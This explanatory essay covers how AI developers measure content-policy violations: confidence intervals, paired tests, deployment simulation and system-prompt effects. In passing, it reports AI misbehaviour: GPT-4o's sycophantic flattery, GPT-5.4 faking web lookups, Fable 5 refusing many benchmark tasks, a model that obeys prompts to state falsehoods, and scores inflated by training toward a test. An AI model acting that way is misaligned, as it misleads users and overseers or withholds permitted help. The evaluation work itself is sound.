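Anthropic printed margins of error in the Claude Opus 4 card, which makes its comparisons much easier to check. Opus 4 had a harmless response rate of 98.43%, give or take 0.30 points, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 98.96%, give or take 0.22. If these are 95% margins from independent samples, the margin for the difference is

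√(0.30² + 0.22²) ≈ 0.37

The difference of 0.53 points is larger than that, so it is probably real. Anthropic said the models performed similarly but acknowledged a slightly higher rate of harmful responses, which it attributed partly to Opus 4's greater ability in biology. The violation rate rose by about half, from 1.04% to 1.57%.

Anthropic's margins are also wider than the simple formula would suggest. About 6,600 independent prompts would give a margin of 0.30 points, yet the company ran tens of thousands per model. It tested in several languages, with and without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons for longer before responding). A model that handles a question well in French will probably handle it well in German, so translations provide less information than new questions, and a margin that treated all the prompts as independent would be too narrow.

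### Giving both models the same prompts

A developer can detect smaller differences by giving both models the same prompts and comparing them one by one. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 10,000 prompts, the new one fails 120, and they have 90 failures in common. Only 40 prompts separate them: ten that only the old model failed and 30 that only the new one failed. Write *b* for the first number and *c* for the second. The difference in violation rates is (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*, and its standard error is

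√( *b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)² ÷ *n* ) ÷ *n*

The difference here is 0.20 points, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.32. If the models had been tested on separate samples and each had failed as many times as it did here, the interval would have been −0.09 to 0.49, and the developer could not have ruled out chance.

Pairing helps because a difficult set of prompts raises both models' failure rates, so this source of variation mostly cancels in the difference between them. The benefit depends on how much the failures overlap. If two models have rates of 0.95% and 1.05% and disagree on 0.4% of prompts, pairing reduces the number of prompts needed from 155,000 with separate samples to about 31,000. If their failures are unrelated, pairing has almost no benefit. Successive checkpoints of one model should fail on many of the same prompts, which makes pairing especially useful during training.

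Outsiders can't do this calculation from two published percentages. They would need to know *b* and *c*, or at least how many failures the models shared.

### Why scores from different cards don't form a trend

Differences between the violation rates in a company's cards over several years reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

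In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.43% for Claude Opus 4. For its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published in August, the company added policy areas, replaced a few prompts and tested only in English. On this revised test, Opus 4 scored below 98% and the new Opus 4.1 scored 98.76%. Comparing Opus 4.1's score with Opus 4's May score would show an improvement of 0.33 percentage points, less than half the improvement on the revised test.

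The older model may change as well. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and June 2026 without changing its name, and the August card lists the three versions separately:

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant at launch | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Self-harm | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |

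OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol scored 5.6 points worse on sexual content. Sol scored 7.8 points better than the launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant, but the June update is the right comparison for people whose default model was about to change.

Scores also depend on the model's settings. Claude Opus 4 failed on 2.08% of harmful requests in its standard mode and 1.06% with extended thinking. That gap is about twice the difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, so a developer could create an apparent regression or hide a real one just by changing the setting between system cards.

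Even scores in the same card may measure different things. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on the standard self-harm test, which measures the share of conversations whose final response complied with the policy. It scored 0.901 on a test in which simulated users hold long conversations with it, but that score is the share of all the model's messages that complied. A model that seriously broke the policy in one of its ten messages but complied in the last would score 1 on the first measure and 0.9 on the second, though most people would consider the conversation a failure.

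The best remedy is to run the older model again whenever the test changes. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it introduced a set of multi-turn conversations about elections and tested both Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline responses. This makes the two models comparable, but a series of such comparisons doesn't establish a trend, as Google's Flash model cards show. To measure a trend, a developer would have to keep the same test and grader for years and rerun every model, and the test would probably still become saturated.

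### Training towards the test

Developers test models partly to find faults they can correct. Once a developer has used a prompt to correct a fault, that prompt is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in other cases. For example, a developer could train a model on questions about *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* until it never named the harbourmaster. The spoiler test would then show a violation rate of 0%, even if the model still gave away the endings of other mystery novels.

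Training a model on cases similar to those in a test can raise its score without improving its behaviour elsewhere, even if the exact test prompts stay out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models and a test built on fictional ethical dilemmas. When they trained a model on cases like those in the test, its score improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas also reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The test measured the model's own conduct, which is closer to alignment than to content policy, but the risk should be similar for a content test whenever a developer fixes failures by training on similar examples.

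A developer can also overfit to a test without training on any of it, by choosing the checkpoint with the best score. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 2%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 prompts. The scores will differ by chance, and the lowest will be about 1.3% on average. If the developer releases that checkpoint and publishes its score, it will understate the model's violation rate by about a third. Testing the model on a new set of prompts would give a rate of about 2%.

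The usual safeguard against tuning a model to the test is to withhold some prompts from the people who train it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google DeepMind's assurance team gave the developers its high-level findings but held out the prompts "to prevent overfitting". The later Gemini 3 Pro card describes independent red teams and high-level feedback but does not mention held-out prompts. Even a held-out set gradually becomes a less reliable test, because each round of feedback gives the developers some information about its contents.

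Scoring rules can also distort comparisons. OpenAI notes that longer answers can raise a model's score on HealthBench, its test of health advice, without being more useful or safer, so it adjusts the scores for length. The adjustment increased GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant from 1.2 points to 3.6 because Sol's answers were shorter. On a content-policy test, by contrast, a model can improve its score by saying less.

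### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The comparisons above can detect a regression only in something the developer measures. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

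In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the new version of its model had generally done well in pre-release evaluations. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the new version because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

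The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check. This also makes the A/B result less reassuring than it must have seemed. If training had taught the model to win users' approval, it was likely to do well in a test of that approval, whatever it told them.

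Most of this behaviour would not have counted as a violation in the content tests of the time. Praising a bad business plan breaks no rule against hate, gore or sexual content, so a model could become much more sycophantic while its violation rates stayed the same. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when other test results were good.

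## How test scores relate to harmful outputs in ordinary use

A new model that beats its predecessor on a challenge set of hard prompts can be expected to break the policy less often in public use only if it has improved on ordinary prompts too, and if users keep asking for much the same things.

Prevalence has the same form as the violation rate on a test set, with ordinary use in place of the test. Write *U*(*x*) for the share of prompts in ordinary use that are *x*, and *v*(*x*), as before, for the chance that the model's response to *x* is a violation:

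*P* = Σ *U*(*x*) · *v*(*x*)

A challenge set gives most of its weight to prompts that hardly anyone sends. A model can therefore improve on those prompts while getting worse on the ones people commonly send.

Suppose a developer builds a challenge set from users who press the model for the ending of *The Lamp at Harrow Pier*. It trains a new model to resist them, but the new model also writes chattier book recommendations, which now and then name the killer. A million responses in ordinary use might then look like this:

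| Kind of request | Responses | Violations, old model | Violations, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User presses for the ending | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 20 (2%) |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 50 (0.005%) | 120 (0.012%) |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 90 | 140 |

The violation rate on the challenge set halves, but violations in ordinary use rise by more than half.

The best public evidence on how often this happens comes from OpenAI. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues compared challenge-set scores with measured prevalence across three releases and tested deployment simulation as an alternative.

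### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
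4. Fix a grader for each category, including any new ones. The share of responses that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and report how far off the forecasts were.

The last step makes the method unusually easy to check, because developers can compare a forecast of 12 violations per 100,000 responses with the rate in real traffic. They can't do that with a challenge-set score of 0.95. The simulated conversations are also realistic enough that GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

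In each simulated conversation, the new model writes only one response, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. The simulation therefore can't show whether the new model would have steered the user away from a topic three messages earlier. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with "Thinking" models: roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding agent and the API. The prevalence of harmful outputs could be quite different in the excluded traffic. For example, someone with an embarrassing request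 may well prefer a Temporary Chat, and some companies use the API to build roleplay or companion products.

The study tracked 20 categories, 11 about content and 9 about behaviour such as inventing web search results. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real outcomes. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect, so those are weaker evidence.

They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses the challenge-set scores from OpenAI's system cards, and the other assumes that the new model will have the same prevalence as the old one.

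### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI has challenge-set scores for nine of the content categories. With three releases, that gives 27 cases in which to ask whether each method correctly predicted a rise or a fall:

| Change in prevalence | Cases | Simulation right | Challenge set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

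The challenge sets most clearly failed to predict changes in ordinary use for violent wrongdoing, which means going along with requests for help with violent crime. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the violation rate on the challenge set more than doubled, from 1.8% to 4.1%, but prevalence in ordinary use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses. The simulated rate fell by nearly the same proportion as prevalence, from 26.1 to 14.3. The challenge-set rate and prevalence moved in opposite directions again for GPT-5.4, when the violation rate rose from 2.1% to 2.9% and prevalence fell from 24.9 to 15.9.

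Both methods predicted the wrong direction of change for sexual content in GPT-5.2. Its challenge-set rate fell from 6.6% to 3.9% and its simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but its prevalence rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. In the next round of comparisons, Williams and colleagues report a simulated rate of 100.3 for the same model. This simulation presumably started from GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas the forecast had to use GPT-5.1's. If so, the conversations had probably changed, perhaps because users had learned which requests the new model would comply with. Changes to the simulation software could also explain part of the difference.

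The result of 12 against seven somewhat overstates simulation's advantage. Three of the challenge set's six misses are ties on extremism, where every model had a violation rate of 0%. The test was too easy to give any prediction, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Simulation got all three right, but each time the simulated rate moved by only about 0.5 or 0.6 per 100,000, or about one response in a sample of 200,000.

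Excluding extremism, simulation was right on nine of the ten large changes and the challenge sets on seven. They disagreed only on the two cases of violent wrongdoing, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, but some of these hardly matter. For example, the self-harm rate fell only from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blinded forecasts, each method was right in seven of nine categories.

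A better challenge-set score is modest evidence of fewer violations in ordinary use. In the 24 cases where the score changed, it moved in the same direction as the prevalence of violations 16 times.

### How close the forecasts came

The size of a change, as well as its direction, matters for a release decision. The next table gives the content results for GPT-5.4, with violations per 100,000 responses in the last three columns.

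| Category | GPT-5.4 on the challenge set | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | No score | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
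| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Mental health | No score | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The challenge-set results in the first column poorly predict the prevalence of violations in ordinary use, shown in the last column. GPT-5.4 failed far more of the graphic-violence prompts than the sexual-content prompts, yet in ordinary use sexual-content violations were eight times as common as graphic-violence violations. The failure rate on the challenge set is about 60 times the prevalence in ordinary use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence. In two categories, the model passed every challenge prompt but still produced violations in ordinary conversations.

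To turn challenge-set scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category, using the three earlier models:

log(prevalence) = α · log(challenge-set violation rate) + β

Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the method works badly when a score reaches zero. For non-violent wrongdoing, the resulting estimate was 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the true figure.

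Simulating deployment forecasts the rate of harmful outputs in ordinary use directly, without converting it from a test score. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error of these forecasts as a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be forecast as either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Among the content categories for GPT-5.4, the worst forecasts were for extremism, which was too low by a factor of 3.5, and emotional reliance, which was too low by a factor of three.

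Across all three releases and 20 categories, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give actual rates a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's earlier rates.

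Simulation also predicted the total poorly. Across the 11 categories, GPT-5.2 had about 242 violations per 100,000 responses, counting a response twice if it broke two policies. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 222, but the real figure was 312. Comparing two simulations, which should cancel errors common to both, doesn't help much. In the nine categories with challenge-set scores, the simulated total fell from 222 to 208 while the real total rose from 225 to 274. The simulated fall is within sampling error, so simulation showed no clear change and missed a rise of about a fifth. The plain average of the nine challenge-set rates rose from 5.5% to 6.4%, in the same direction as the real total.

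### The tests that OpenAI registered in advance

Williams and colleagues had publicly registered how they would judge the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they looked at the outcomes. They scored each forecast *p* against the *K* violations that they later found among *N* real responses:

loss = −[ *K* · log *p* + (*N* − *K*) · log(1 − *p*) ] ÷ *N*

A lower loss is better, and on average a forecaster gets the lowest loss by giving the true rate. For each category, the researchers subtracted the simpler method's loss from the simulation's. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers therefore calculated the average difference for all 512 possible combinations of signs across the nine categories. In 24 of them, the average favoured simulation at least as strongly as the observed average did, which gives *p* = 0.047.

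They ran this test on three versions of the forecasts:

| Version | Closer than the old rates | *p* | Closer than the challenge-set estimates | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The April revision followed improvements to the simulation software, made after GPT-5.4 came out but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The researchers made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. They had made a mistake in the challenge-set estimates and had copied one of GPT-5.2's old rates as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made simulation look better than it was. Because of the timing of these corrections, they write that the comparison with challenge sets "should not be described as confirmatory",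 even though its p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold.

In the comparison with the old rates, a result at least this good would occur 66% of the time even if simulation were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The test gives most weight to common categories, and the most common ones are unrelated to content policy. Simulation had no overall advantage in the 11 content categories either. It was closer in seven of them, but its large errors on harassment and emotional reliance slightly outweighed those gains.

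Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made a guess of "no change" hard for simulation to beat. Simulation was closer than that guess in eight of the 11 cases where a category's rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers care most about those cases, but they can't identify them before release.

The largest forecasting error involved behavior that content policy doesn't cover. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method at present.

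Another simulation ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find where the errors came from. The model and the kind of conversation were the same as in reality, so any difference in the results had to come from the simulated set-up or from chance. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't know in advance what users will ask.

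Prevalence also varies over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between that model and the next, so a forecast that is accurate in the first week can be wrong three weeks later. OpenAI adjusts its system prompts and other settings after a release, which may explain some of this variation.

### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI has access to its users' conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection. WildChat's creators gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats published. The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response for 100,000 of these conversations.

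Simulations that used WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for simulations that used OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat simulations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, significantly better than chance. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations are two or three years old and were with much weaker models.

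Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but the graders for content categories don't use it, so this matters less for content than for deception. In principle, anyone with access to several companies' models could run the same 100,000 WildChat conversations through all of them and compare the results. But WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others. The sample is also small. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 self-harm violations per 100,000, an auditor should expect about four, too few to separate two models unless one was several times worse. The whole collection has about a million conversations, so an auditor who could afford to use all of it should expect about 37 violations.

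### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI used deployment simulation for the GPT-5.6 card, but only for Sol, the largest of the three models. It had Sol respond to past GPT-5.5 conversations and compared the results with a simulation of GPT-5.5. OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce about as many content violations as GPT-5.5 on average, including 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses.

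Two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses on mental health fell from about 0.03% to 0.02%. On the challenge sets, however, gore was the only category in which Sol stood out as worse than earlier models.

OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten independent categories, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

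1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and a developer should expect one on average. OpenAI found two, so the rise in sexual content could be real or could be the expected false alarm. Much depends on the size of the simulations. With 100,000 responses in each, a rise from 50 violations to 70 has a *p*-value of about 0.08, which is weak evidence after ten tests. With 200,000, a rise from 100 to 140 has a *p*-value of about 0.01 and is much more convincing. A lenient threshold does make some sense for a safety warning, since a false alarm costs only some extra checking and a missed problem reaches the public.

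OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the result with real traffic. The median error was a factor of 1.2. This shows that the simulated set-up had become quite realistic, but the comparison doesn't test whether people would use Sol in the same way as GPT-5.5.

The forecast of 8.6 for harassment is about a seventh of the 63.4 that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 in March. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had changed its simulation software considerably by the time it made the forecast. The changes were large enough that OpenAI considered a fair check of its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts infeasible. It said it would prioritize such checks for future cards.

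OpenAI does not appear to have published a check of its forecast for Sol against actual traffic. Four weeks after Sol's release, it replaced the version used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and its card for that update has no forecast section. Four weeks should have been long enough for a check, since the one for GPT-5.4 used two weeks of traffic.

The August card reports that in long conversations with simulated users, 9.9% of Sol's messages broke the self-harm policy, three times the 3.3% for the model it was replacing. But when OpenAI tried Sol on real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the disparity. The test may have exaggerated the problem, or the trial may have been too small to detect it. If 4 in 100,000 ordinary responses were self-harm violations, a trial would need about 200,000 graded responses from each model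 to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate, and nearly 600,000 to detect a doubling.

With GPT-6, OpenAI moved away from forecasting content violations. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it used deployment simulation to forecast misaligned behaviour by coding agents inside the company. Across 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. For content, the card gives only scores from challenge sets and similar tests. Neither OpenAI's October update on GPT-6 Sol and Luna nor its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, lists a section on content forecasts. Readers of these cards again have to infer from challenge sets how common violations are in ordinary use.

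### From rates to counts

Even a low rate can mean many violations across many responses. A rate of 8.6 per 100,000 amounts to 86,000 violations in a billion responses, and Sol's forecast of 0.07% for sexual content amounts to 700,000. The rate is better for comparing models, and the count is better for judging how many people a problem might affect.

The rate also depends on whether the developer calculates it per response, per conversation or per user. OpenAI's forecasts are per response. A developer could instead report the share of conversations with at least one violation, or the share of users who received one in a given month. If violations are independent of each other, the formula for repeated jailbreak attempts converts between these rates. For example, a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 responses becomes about 86 per 100,000 conversations of ten responses each, or about 2.5% of users who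 receive 300 responses a month.

In practice, violations cluster among certain users, because some people ask for forbidden content repeatedly and most never do. Suppose a million users receive 300 responses each, and 25,800 of those responses are violations. If the violations are spread randomly, about 25,500 people receive at least one. If each affected person receives 100, only 258 people are affected. The rate per response is the same, but in the first case any user might run into the defect, while in the second a small group is deliberately exploiting the model. Readers could distinguish the two cases if a developer published both the rate per response and the share of users who receive a violation.

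A reported rate can depend heavily on whether the developer counts messages or users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the user estimates correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

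These figures describe what users wrote, and the model may have responded very well. But they suggest another useful denominator, the number of situations in which a particular violation could do serious harm. GPT-5.4's self-harm rate was 3.7 per 100,000 responses. If 50 in every 100,000 messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and all the violations were responses to those messages, then about 7% of the model's responses to them were violations. This is only a rough upper estimate. The two figures come from different models and different months, and OpenAI defined the categories differently. Still, a parent can learn very little about how the model treats a suicidal teenager from a rate per 100,000 responses of every kind, most of them about homework, recipes and code.

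### Failures too rare to sample

Some violations are so harmful that even a few would matter, but random samples often miss them when they are rare. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million responses has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a service that gives a billion responses daily.

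A larger sample is of limited help because such failures are so rare. A developer would need about 30 million responses for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.004% of acceptable responses, that sample would produce about 1,200 false alarms, and someone would have to find about three real failures among them.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has the same limit. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of 700,000 GPT-5.4 responses should have found any new type of misalignment that occurred more than about once in 35,000 responses. They assumed that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times in the sample. Their only evidence for this is that the same audit, run retrospectively, would have caught the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1. That behaviour was fairly common, and they were not using the audit to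 look for new kinds of forbidden content.

The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. Suppose a developer has ten million conversations with 100 violations among them, or one per 100,000. A cheap classifier marks 10,000 conversations as risky, and these contain 90 of the violations. If the developer can afford to simulate 10,000 responses, a uniform sample will probably contain no violations. But if it draws 5,000 from the risky group and 5,000 from the rest, it should find about 45 in the first group, a rate of 0.9%. Since the risky group makes up 0.1% of all conversations, it contributes

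0.1% × 0.9% = 0.9 per 100,000

to the overall prevalence. This is close to the true figure, for the same amount of work.

The weak point is the other 5,000 prompts, which will almost certainly contain no violations. Finding none rules out only rates above about 60 per 100,000. The estimate is good if the classifier finds nearly all the dangerous conversations, but this sample can't confirm that it does.

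The same correction could in theory turn a challenge set into a measure of prevalence. For test prompts drawn according to *D*(*x*), a developer would multiply each result by *U*(*x*) ÷ *D*(*x*), so that prompts which are common in the test but rare in life count for less:

*P* = Σ *D*(*x*) · [ *U*(*x*) ÷ *D*(*x*) ] · *v*(*x*)

A developer can use test scores to estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs in ordinary use only if it knows how common each kind of prompt is, and if every prompt that could cause a violation has some chance of being in the test. Challenge sets don't meet the second condition, because developers leave out prompts that seem easy.

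Other methods try to estimate probabilities too small to observe directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) tested several on very small models. The best results came from searching for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then correcting for the search, as above. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each prompt in a sample was to produce a given bad response. It found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and used this pattern to forecast risks at up to a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. This assumes that the pattern continues and that the later prompts are of the same kind as the earlier ones.

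The second assumption, that people will ask a new model for the same kinds of things they asked the old one, is a problem for every method that starts from old conversations. If a new model can read a whole novel and discuss it aloud, people will ask it questions about the novel that nobody asked its predecessor. Reweighting past conversations can't produce those requests, so someone has to think of them and try them on the model before release.

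## How the tested model differs from the product people use

Even with the right test prompts, a developer could misjudge its product, because people rarely use the model in the form the developer tested. ChatGPT and claude.ai add filters and standing instructions, and their developers keep changing the filters, the instructions and the models. Some of these differences make the product perform better than its published score, and others worse.

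### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI runs its main content tests without system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that block prompts or responses. The GPT-6 Astra card explains that OpenAI wants the model's underlying behaviour to meet its safety standard. This is sensible because a filter can fail, but the safeguards would have stopped some of the violations in the test from reaching a user, so the score tends to make the product look less safe than it is.

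If the model's violation rate is *R* and the safeguards stop a share *g* of its violations, the rate that users see is

*R* × (1 − *g*)

If the model has a violation rate of 2% and safeguards stop 80% of violations, users would see a violation rate of 0.4%. The value of *g* probably varies a lot between categories, because a developer is unlikely to guard against gore as heavily as against child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, and special tools from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, two child-protection organisations, for detecting child sexual abuse material.

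Forecasts from deployment simulation also leave out the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses might violate the company's harassment policy, and expected the real rate to be lower because of its other protections. But forecasting errors can outweigh this effect. GPT-5.4's content violations were about 40% more common than forecast.

For over-refusal, the bias goes the other way, because a filter can block harmless requests that the model would have answered. Anthropic measured Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate of 0.34% on claude.ai without its production safeguards. Elsewhere in the same card, it warns that its cybersecurity classifiers will block some benign uses. If filters wrongly blocked 2% of the benign prompts, the over-refusal rate on claude.ai would be

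0.34% + 99.66% × 2% ≈ 2.3%

or about seven times the published figure.

Outside testers ran into this problem with the previous model, Fable 5. When its safeguards triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. But according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complex work. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's, since most people's sessions involve much less biology and cybersecurity than a difficult benchmark.

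The testers also had to decide whether to count the substitute answers. Artificial Analysis counted them, so its scores reflected both models' performance. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. In Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the prompt-injection results include the switch to Opus 4.8, while the content results cover Fable 5.1 alone.

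Some tests cover the whole product. In one test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, the company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to seek answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers have both good and bad uses. Anthropic reports that the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. A reader would need results for the same questions with the safeguards off to work out how much the safeguards contributed to this result.

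### System prompts

The system prompt can matter more than the choice of model. The next table gives Anthropic's results for multi-turn conversations, as the share in which each model behaved appropriately throughout. The API results are without a system prompt:

| Model | Self-harm, API | Self-harm, claude.ai | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai | Elections, API | Elections, claude.ai |
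|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% | 94% | 84% | 100% | 90% | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 90% | 86% | 99% | 91% | 91% |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% | 88% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Fable 5 | 58% | 100% | 88% | 98% | 88% | 93% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate in self-harm conversations from 40% to 6%. The margins of error are 14 and 7 points, which would fit a test of about 50 conversations. The 34-point drop is about twice its combined margin of 16 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On elections, the system prompt made no consistent difference.

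The measured order of the models on self-harm also changed, with Fable 5 scoring lowest of the four through the API and highest on claude.ai. The margins of error are too wide to show that its rank really changed. Someone choosing a model for a product should look for results from a similar set-up.

A system prompt is also quick to change. Reviewers noticed that the new model sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. These responses all discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards human support, but Anthropic still considered the implication undesirable. Before the launch, the company updated the claude.ai system prompt to tell the model not to describe self-harm as effective, which partly solved the problem. Businesses that use the API don't automatically get this instruction, so Anthropic encourages them to add comparable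 protections.

The API score therefore usually makes the model look worse than it is for claude.ai users. For people who use another company's product, the score could make the model look better or worse than it is. A bookshop chatbot instructed never to reveal an ending will probably give away the killer in *The Lamp at Harrow Pier* less often than the same model without instructions. A fan site that tells the model to discuss every plot twist freely will give the killer away more often. Models do follow some bad instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to obey system prompts that asked it to state falsehoods, when it judged the harm to be low.

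A score measured with a protective system prompt has the opposite bias. xAI measured an answer rate of 0.00 for Grok 4 Fast with a safety policy in the system prompt, and a business that leaves the policy out may get a worse result.
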